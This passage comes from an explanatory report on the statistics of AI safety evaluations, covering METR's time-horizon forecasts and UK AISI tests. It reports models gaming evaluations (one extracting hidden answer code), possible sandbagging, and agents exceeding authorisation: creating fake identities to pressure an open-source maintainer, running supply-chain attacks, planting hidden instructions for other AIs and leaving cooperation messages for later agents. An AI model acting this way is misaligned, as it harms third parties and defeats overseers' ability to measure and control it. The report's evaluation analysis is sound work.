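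METR has good reasons to prefer its main result. It considered the 14 cases unambiguous. Removing faulty tasks after reviewing just the failures can only raise the score, and it raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same 28 per cent, so the comparison between the models did not change. Still, an agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on risk therefore has reason to look at the higher figures too. METR did, and judged that even a time horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning.

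By June 2026 the decision about how to score cheating had become much more important. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR scored cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it scored cheating as success. When METR excluded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

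METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's own test, designed to measure the model's abilities independently, therefore contributed little to that conclusion.

### From 2 hours 42 minutes to "low risk"

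A time horizon alone does not measure risk. METR's conclusion about Codex-Max also depended on several other premises, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Basis | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Codex-Max has a horizon of about 2 h 42 min, in line with the trend | Runs on METR's tasks | Measured |
| Its true abilities are not dramatically greater | METR's checks, plus OpenAI's statements about hidden abilities and better ways to run the model | Partly measured, partly developer assurance |
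| Its design and training contain no change that matters for these risks | Results in line with the trend, plus OpenAI's statements | Mostly developer assurance |
| OpenAI's models will stay below 20 hours for six months | Past growth, plus confidential information from OpenAI | Extrapolated, with some developer assurance |
| A 20-hour horizon is too short for either precursor | Experience with earlier agents | Judgement |
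| Without either precursor, the risk of an AI takeover is low | METR's account of how a takeover might happen | Judgement |

To support the fourth premise, METR estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models and applied them to a range of starting values for Codex-Max. It also added 60 days of growth in case OpenAI had equally capable models internally that long before release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This produced a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

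The worst case was sensitive to the scoring. With cheating counted as success and the faulty tasks removed, the upper end of the interval for Codex-Max was already 17.4 hours in November. That is longer than METR's worst case for the following April, although this scoring is designed to favour the model.

All these projections assume no major algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR says it can't rule out either, so its conclusion is conditional on neither happening. The projections also assume that difficulty keeps rising with human completion time in much the same way on longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's measure, finds no prior reason to expect this beyond the range of existing tasks.

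The fifth premise matters most, and no experiment in the two weeks tested it directly. METR argues that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tidy tasks. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI tools improved productivity little or not at all.

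METR also makes a more specific argument about AI research. Checking and correcting an agent's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time a researcher would need to write it, at least in some areas. A researcher who has to do that cannot become ten times faster, however quickly the agent works. The argument is persuasive as long as people keep checking the code. Bodkin and colleagues worry that staff at AI companies may already be losing their understanding of it, and METR's argument is less reassuring if staff stop trying to understand the code.

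METR points out that rogue replication would require an agent to keep operating while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it. An agent that fails half of its 20-hour tasks seems unlikely to manage that for long. This judgement is reasonable, but the measurements can't settle whether it is correct.

### What METR took on trust

METR published a summary of OpenAI's developer assurances, which are statements that an evaluator relies on without checking them. It says plainly that it did not verify them independently and assumed they were true. OpenAI assured METR that:

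- nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the measured capabilities fitted the increase in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume;
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically;
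- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit.

Some of these statements concern facts that an outsider with access to training records could check, while others concern what OpenAI's employees knew. The second kind can be less useful even when it is completely honest, because someone can truthfully report knowing of no contrary evidence when nobody has looked for any.

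In its own checks, METR gave the agent a large token budget and found little benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. It also tried other scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools and manages its work. One was OpenAI's Codex, and another used compaction, a feature that lets the model continue a task after filling its working memory. Both appeared to perform worse than METR's usual scaffold, although METR could not test them on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI notes in the system card that METR may not have made full use of compaction.

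The hardest possibility to exclude was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR expected that Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR test. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. Thirty of them came from scenarios that tempted the agent to commit murder, blackmail someone or leak information. It did none of these, but thirty clean runs can't rule out even a fairly common failure.

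The transcripts are informative only to the extent that the reasoning in them is honest, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance about training to judge whether it was. Apollo Research tested the same final checkpoint and found that it strategically sandbagged more often than GPT-5 on some tasks. This makes the absence of evidence in METR's tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Codex-Max held back in them. METR's better argument is that the result matched other benchmarks and the expected trend, so a model hiding a large advantage would have had to do so consistently across many tests. However, OpenAI supplied some of the benchmark scores.

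### What METR left out, and what OpenAI could block

METR did not assess whether Codex-Max was aligned. It also left out deliberate misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is therefore wrong to quote the report as finding that Codex-Max was "safe".

METR also decided not to assess whether Codex-Max might sabotage its developer's work, although it had assessed this for GPT-5. It made this decision because it was finding it harder to define which kinds of sabotage to cover. It thought a convincing answer might require much closer collaboration with the developer. METR still looked for signs that the model had tampered with the evidence.

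The main tests of GPT-5.6 Sol did not cover alignment, though METR did record cheating and concealment of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, but warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. According to METR, evaluators can't tell whether this has happened from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

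METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report before publication. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

OpenAI would have had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol includes the same note.

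This right matters even if OpenAI never used it. The conclusion about Codex-Max depended on confidential answers, so OpenAI could have blocked an alarming conclusion based on similar material. A company has much less reason to block good news. A reassuring report published under these terms is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the same report from an evaluator free to publish either result. METR got that freedom only later, for its public Frontier Risk Report.

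### How the forecast turned out

The OpenAI models METR measured by April 2026 stayed within its worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR estimated time horizons of about six and a half hours for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports about 5.7 hours for the next model, GPT-5.4, under METR's standard scoring. All three estimates are less than half the worst case.

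If cheating had counted as success, GPT-5.4 would have reached about 13 hours, almost exactly the worst case. But METR had based its forecast on the stricter scoring. Counting cheating as success would also have raised the starting value for Codex-Max, and probably the forecast.

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so the forecast and the later results use slightly different scales. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. Switching to the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent. Codex-Max's horizon rose by 37 per cent, from 2 hours 53 minutes (a slightly revised figure for the old suite) to 3 hours 57 minutes.

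There is no exact conversion, but applying these changes to the worst case gives roughly 15 to 21 hours on the new scale. A correction to METR's calculations in March 2026 then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Even with the smallest increase and the full reduction, the worst case would be about 12 hours, still twice GPT-5.4's result.

This check has two gaps. First, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but METR's update of 8 May included no time horizon for it, and METR had not published one before then. Second, the forecast also covered models that OpenAI had not yet released. On METR's assumption of a 60-day lead, a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in late June, could have existed inside OpenAI in late April. Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is still under the worst case, but the interval extends to 40 hours, and METR doesn't trust the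 measurement.

METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's progressed faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in METR's March analysis. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is above the forecast's original worst case, though not clearly above it after accounting for the new suite. Anyone who treated the forecast as a limit for the whole industry would have had little or no margin left within six months.

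METR also warned in May that measurements from its current suite are unreliable above 16 hours. Its argument about Codex-Max depended on OpenAI's models staying below 20 hours, so METR can no longer use the suite to determine reliably whether a model near that limit has crossed it.

The successful forecast is only weak evidence that METR's method works. METR chose a bound that growth should exceed only rarely, so a much less accurate method could also have succeeded. The later measurements also do not test the premise that a 20-hour horizon is too short for either precursor, because no OpenAI model has a reliable measurement near 20 hours. METR's June judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research is consistent with its earlier conclusion, but it comes from the same evaluator and again relies partly on information from OpenAI.

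## How many runs does it take before finding nothing means something?

METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through 30 runs of scenarios that tempted it to do serious harm, and it did none. How reassuring this is depends on how likely an agent that sometimes does harm would be to do none in 30 runs. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, we can calculate that probability with one line of algebra.

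### The limit that a clean record sets

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of ten clean runs. An agent that fails half the time has a chance of about one in a thousand, so ten clean runs are good evidence that an agent's failure rate is lower than that.

By convention, the cut-off is 5 per cent. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

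(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three is a shortcut for this formula. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate gets this record |
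|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.001% | Practically zero |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level to 99 per cent also takes more runs, because the rule becomes 4.6/n, and a bound of 1 per cent then takes about 460 clean runs.

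The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A 95% confidence level does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. To calculate a probability for this particular agent, an evaluator has to assume how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, 30 clean runs give a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.2%, which is almost the same as the bound.

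Evaluators who plan exactly 299 runs should expect many agents with failure rates below the 1 per cent limit to fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing every run without a failure, and an agent with a rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. After one failure, the evaluators need 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same limit. They should decide beforehand whether they will extend the test in that case, because testers who keep going until they get a passing result will pass too many bad agents.

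A clean record can be strong evidence when failures would otherwise be common. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, compares two possible failure rates for an agent, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A clean record over 520 trials shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards the lower rate. Kaur calls this stronger evidence than a single observed failure. That is less striking than it sounds, because an agent with the higher rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure would also favour the lower rate.

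### METR's three scenarios

METR did ten runs in each of its three scenarios (murder, blackmail and leaking information). Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in each scenario.

Pooling the runs gives a limit of 9.5 per cent, but this applies to each scenario only if the agent has the same failure rate in all three. There is little reason to assume that, since an agent might refuse to kill anyone and still readily leak a document. If it leaked in 25 per cent of runs in that scenario and did nothing else wrong, it would still have a 6 per cent chance of producing the clean record METR observed. Without the assumption of a common rate, the pooled limit holds only for the average failure rate across the three scenarios, which is less useful.

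METR didn't claim more than this. It called its sample "very limited" and said it drew no confident conclusions from it.

### From runs to days, and to millions of tasks

Some tests have no natural unit to count as a run, because the agents stay on and people come and go. Testers can count time instead. If incidents occur at a constant average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives another rule of three, λ ≈ 3/T.

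A study the size of *Agents of Chaos*, with six agents running for 14 days, covers 84 agent-days. If it found no incidents, the upper bound would be 3/84, or about 0.036 incidents per agent per day, which comes to 13 per agent-year. A company that planned to give each of its 100 employees such an agent couldn't rule out 1,300 incidents a year on this evidence.

To lower the limit to one incident per agent-year, the testers would need about three agent-years without an incident. They could run the six agents for six months or 78 agents for two weeks. The second option fits the schedule but relies more heavily on the incident rate staying constant. An agent with months of accumulated memory and contacts may behave differently from one that is two weeks old.

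The number of tasks an agent does matters as much as its failure rate. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks will fail about ten times a day if it does a million tasks a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are misfiled emails, but probably not if they are leaked medical records.

Two weeks of testing is far too short to confirm such a rate, which would take 299,572 clean runs. METR's time-horizon evaluations manage about 1,000 runs a day at best, and at that pace the test would last 300 days. Fourteen days without a failure could not rule out a rate as high as about 1 in 4,700, or 214 failures a day for a system handling a million tasks daily. Simpler tests run faster, and Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials might be feasible. Even that many clean trials could not rule out 30 failures a day.

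### Ten runs out of 122

When a test does find failures, evaluators can estimate the failure rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents from seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions.

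In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

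Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. If UK AISI had done only ten runs, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of not seeing the behaviour at all, assuming the runs were independent and drew on the same mix of models.

The interval comes from a method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. The more familiar textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 3.3 to 13.1 per cent. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. It works badly when there are few observations or few failures. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of 0 per cent with no uncertainty, even after three runs.

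Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples lowered that figure further. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", valid but wider than necessary.

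When software calculates an exact interval, it usually splits the 5 per cent error between both ends, so for 30 clean runs it gives an upper limit of 11.6 per cent instead of 9.5. Both limits are correct, but an evaluator should state which one they used.

### Which conditions the 8 per cent belongs to

UK AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The public can't use the models in this configuration. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Hard or impossible tasks may make agents more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even with correct instructions. UK AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people. It had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need this instruction.

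The 8 per cent also averages over models with very different records. UK AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models and says that one run of GPT-5.6 Sol was among the ten. The other counts in this table come from subtraction, and the intervals use Wilson's method.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
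| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

If every model had counted equally, the average would have been 3.4 per cent. The overall figure mostly reflects how many of the runs used Mythos 5, so it shouldn't be quoted as a figure for AI agents in general.

All these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent and were not separate incidents.

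UK AISI also didn't set out to measure this behaviour. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system, and investigators then went back through the runs. Rates that people calculate because something has gone wrong tend to be higher than the long-run rate, since people don't write incident reports about periods when nothing goes wrong. UK AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should help correct this bias.

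UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. It does claim that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and the ten runs are ample evidence for that.

### Runs that resemble one another

Even when agents can't leave each other messages, the results of different runs may share a cause, such as having the same tester. A tester who is good at impersonation will try it repeatedly, and one who never thinks of it will miss any weakness to it in every session. Ten sessions by the same person therefore reveal less than ten sessions by ten people.

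Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per tester and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions by the same tester. ρ is 0 if knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if they always match. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose 20 testers do ten sessions each, and the correlation between sessions by the same tester is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 sessions are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. If all 200 were clean, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 4.2 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

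Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly, for example by giving each tester their own failure rate drawn from a common distribution (a beta-binomial model). For the same 200 clean sessions, this model gives a limit of about 2.8 per cent, which falls between the rough method's limit, which was too high, and the limit from treating all 200 sessions as independent, which was too low. If each tester's sessions always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent observations and the limit would rise to 13.9 per cent.

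Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a test that found nothing, because every outcome is the same, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume a value. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same code repository. With groups of ten, 200 runs would count as about 26 independent runs at the first value and about 150 at the second. Neither value comes from safety tests of agents, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate for human testers.

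Confidence intervals can be much too narrow if they ignore similarities between test problems. Qiu scored a small maths model on 100 problems, first using 100 templates and then using ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, but the ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

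Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of results within each group, or cluster. On one reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. Miller also asks evaluators to publish the number of clusters next to the number of questions. This is good advice for any test, but the correction needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size they tried. Miller generally prefers the textbook formula for standard errors, which suits benchmarks with thousands of questions better than two weeks of agent runs.

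The same reasoning applies to scenarios. METR's ten runs per scenario help to show what the agent does in those three situations, but the sample size for judging how it behaves in tempting situations generally is closer to three. Even if METR had picked its scenarios at random and established beyond doubt that the agent behaves well in each, the agent could still misbehave in up to 63 per cent of other scenarios.

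Repeats are still useful, because one run can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, matched the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5 per cent of the time. But the benefit of repeats soon levels off. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. When the number of runs is fixed, spreading them over new scenarios is better than repeating old ones, provided that the testers have time to write new ones.

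### Failures that nobody notices

The formulas so far assume that testers recognise every failure. If they or their software catch only a share s of failures, the formulas give a limit on s × p, and the limit on p is 1/s times as high. If a detector misses a fifth of failures, a limit of 9.5 per cent becomes 11.9 per cent, and testers need 373 clean runs instead of 299 to support a limit of 1 per cent.

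METR's monitor had previously caught 79 per cent of artificial examples of sandbagging. It flagged seven of 51 transcripts from Codex-Max, but people read those seven and found that all were false alarms. If the 51 runs were independent, finding no confirmed cases would put the 95 per cent upper limit on the sandbagging rate at 5.7 per cent, or 7.2 per cent after allowing for the monitor's misses. Without the human review, METR might have reported sandbagging in 14 per cent of runs.

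This correction is small compared with the others but the least certain. The 79 per cent figure is for artificial examples, and real sandbagging may be harder to spot. If the agent leaves no trace of sandbagging in its written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning will catch none of it, and no number of clean runs can limit how often it might be happening. Evaluators can at least plant known failures among the transcripts and report how many their reviewers find.

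### Attacks are not a sample of ordinary use

Testers choose attacks they hope will work, so the share that succeeds depends on the testers as well as the agent. It can't serve as the agent's failure rate with ordinary customers.

To convert the success rate of attacks into a failure rate across all requests, an evaluator needs to know how common attacks are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and a tenth of attacks succeed. Then one request in 100,000 is a successful attack, or ten a day for an agent that handles a million requests a day. Mistakes on ordinary requests add to that total. The share of requests that are attacks won't stay fixed, because people who find an attack that works will repeat it and tell others.

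A clean result has the same problem, because a model could pass every test prompt and still fail often on kinds of requests the test hardly contains. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Kaur acknowledges that the real messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

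### Why silence under attack can still be informative

An evaluator could fairly object that the formulas understate the value of the tests. If 20 skilled people attack an agent for two weeks and fail, that is surely stronger evidence of safety than 20 random customers using it for two weeks without a problem.

Kaur agrees, and explains that this depends on how much more often an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe agent than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. An unsafe agent therefore has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the campaign and an acceptable one has a 90 per cent chance, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by nine. If the two kinds of agent were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this one is acceptable rises from 50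 to 90 per cent. Shifting the odds as much with ordinary prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them without a failure, if unsafe agents fail on 0.1 per cent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 per cent.

An attack can also be too strong to be a useful test if it breaks nearly every agent. If it breaks 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence of safety than one failed campaign of the first kind.

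A whole campaign counts as one trial. If an expert tries 100 variations, each building on the last, counting them as 100 trials would make the result look far stronger than it is. A second trial requires another person to start from scratch, without the first person's notes.

The argument depends on evidence that the attackers would have succeeded against an unsafe agent. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which the testers first attack an agent they know to be vulnerable and record how often they succeed. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, so the chance that any one tester would find that weakness was clearly well below 90 per cent.

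### What to publish with a clean result

Testers can easily report most of what readers need: the number of runs, the number of failures, what counted as a run, how the runs were grouped, and how well the testers could detect a failure. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one measure of harm reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how similar the trials were to one another.

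Even an exact count can measure the wrong rate. In the model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a harmful response, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that would matter to customers.

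*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation, is a better model. It found no false positives among 20 test components and reported an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-positive rate, compared with a tolerance of 20 per cent set in advance. It also noted that the limit doesn't apply to kinds of component it hadn't tested. A tolerance of 20 per cent would be far too high for an agent that handles private data, but readers can object to it because the paper states it.

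## What should the agent's failures be compared with?

Readers can't tell from the count alone whether seven agent failures in two weeks is a lot. Dividing the count by the number of attempts gives a failure rate, but even a rate is hard to judge without a baseline, which is the result of a comparison case. A failure rate of 35 per cent is an improvement if last year's model failed 60 per cent of the time, but alarming if the clerk who used to do the work failed 1 per cent of the time.

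Comparisons between models also depend on whether failures are counted in total or per run. In the July 2026 incident, UK AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of 8.5. Because Mythos 5 had more runs, the ratio per run is lower, at about 6.9.

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, point out that incident reports can identify harms but can't provide rates or valid comparisons unless someone has defined the population at risk. *Agents of Chaos* also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether other agents or human assistants would have done better.

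### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | Is the new release better or worse? | Both may be unsafe |
| A rival model | Would another product be safer? | The test may suit one model better |
| A person doing the same job | Does giving the work to an agent add risk? | People and agents rarely work under the same conditions |
| The same agent without its safeguard | How much harm does the safeguard prevent? | The developer has to let the evaluator switch it off |
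| The same agent before a change | Did the change help? | Something else may have changed at the same time |

The right baseline depends on the decision. A company choosing between two products needs results for both, while a hospital that wants to replace its appointment clerks needs to know how often the clerks make mistakes.

The previous model is often the most convenient comparison, because it can attempt the same tasks in the same week, but this baseline changes with every release. Suppose each new model fails 20 per cent more often than the last, and everyone accepts each increase as small. A failure rate of 10 per cent then reaches about 25 per cent after five releases. Only a fixed limit on the acceptable rate would prevent this.

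### What a control group adds

A control group goes through the same test without the thing under study. Assigning people or agents to the groups at random makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody thought to measure.

A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows how much the choice of comparison can change the reading of a result. Language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such help makes a difference in a real laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with AI help or with the internet only. The researchers registered the study in advance, and independent assessors judged the results.

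Of the novices with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. About as many novices succeeded without AI, but a study without the internet-only control group could have reported that AI had enabled four novices to do work that normally takes training.

AI help may still make a difference. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. In relative terms, AI help could have cut the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. They tested models from mid-2025,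 so the result may not hold for later ones.

Control groups are much easier to arrange with agents than with people. An evaluator can start two copies of an agent from the same saved state, give one a new safeguard, and keep everything else the same.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

In September 2026 UK AISI compared three OpenAI models on the kind of behaviour behind its July incident. It asked each agent to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and recorded whether the agent also attacked outside software projects without being asked to. Language models simulated the entire scenario, so the agents never touched a real project (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

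*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was run on a smaller set of tests. Neither this article nor Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the total number of runs. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 38 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it if the runs were independent. The real number is probably larger, since a follow-up comparison alone covered 99 runs of Astra.

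An automated reply in the test may have affected the models differently. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received that encouragement. Repeating the runs with a reply that clearly refuses permission would show how much of the gap between the models is due to the encouragement. UK AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. That would distort the comparison if some models notice more often than others.

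UK AISI also compared Astra's behaviour before and after rewriting its instructions to say more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. It used the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour. Constantin reports that full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or from 52 to 8 per cent. If UK AISI chose the ten scenarios on the basis of those same 50 runs, some of the fall would have happened anyway, because scenarios chosen for their bad results tend to produce milder ones the second time. That is unlikely to explain a fall of 44 points. Clearer instructions seem to help a great deal, and customers can write them without the developer's permission, but full attacks still occurred in about one run in 12.

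UK AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. Running the same scenarios with the classifiers on would show how many attacks they stop. Without that comparison, the 29.2 per cent figure measures only how often the model attempted something the classifiers would need to block, not how often an attack would get past them.

OpenAI's own comparison of Astra and Sol had the opposite result. Its safety overview states that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The security company Socket gives some of the numbers in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol. If both models did the same number of tasks, that gap is also unlikely to be due to chance.

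Both results can be true, because UK AISI measured one kind of misbehaviour in scenarios built around it, while OpenAI counted many kinds across tens of thousands of tasks. Even in OpenAI's data, searches for credentials were flagged more often with Astra than with Sol. Anyone who claims that a new model is safer than the last should therefore say which behaviour they mean, and under what conditions.

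### Tests that are too hard or too easy

If two agents score zero, the test can't separate them. This is called a floor effect. Two agents that solve none of 20 tasks may be equally weak, or one of them may be close to solving half. When the score is a count of unsafe acts, two zeros may mean that both agents are safe or that the scenarios gave them no reason to act unsafely. The biology trial came close to this problem because few people in either group succeeded.

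GPT-5.5's clean record is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Good evidence that its attack rate was lower than Sol's 6.3 per cent would have required at least 47 clean runs.

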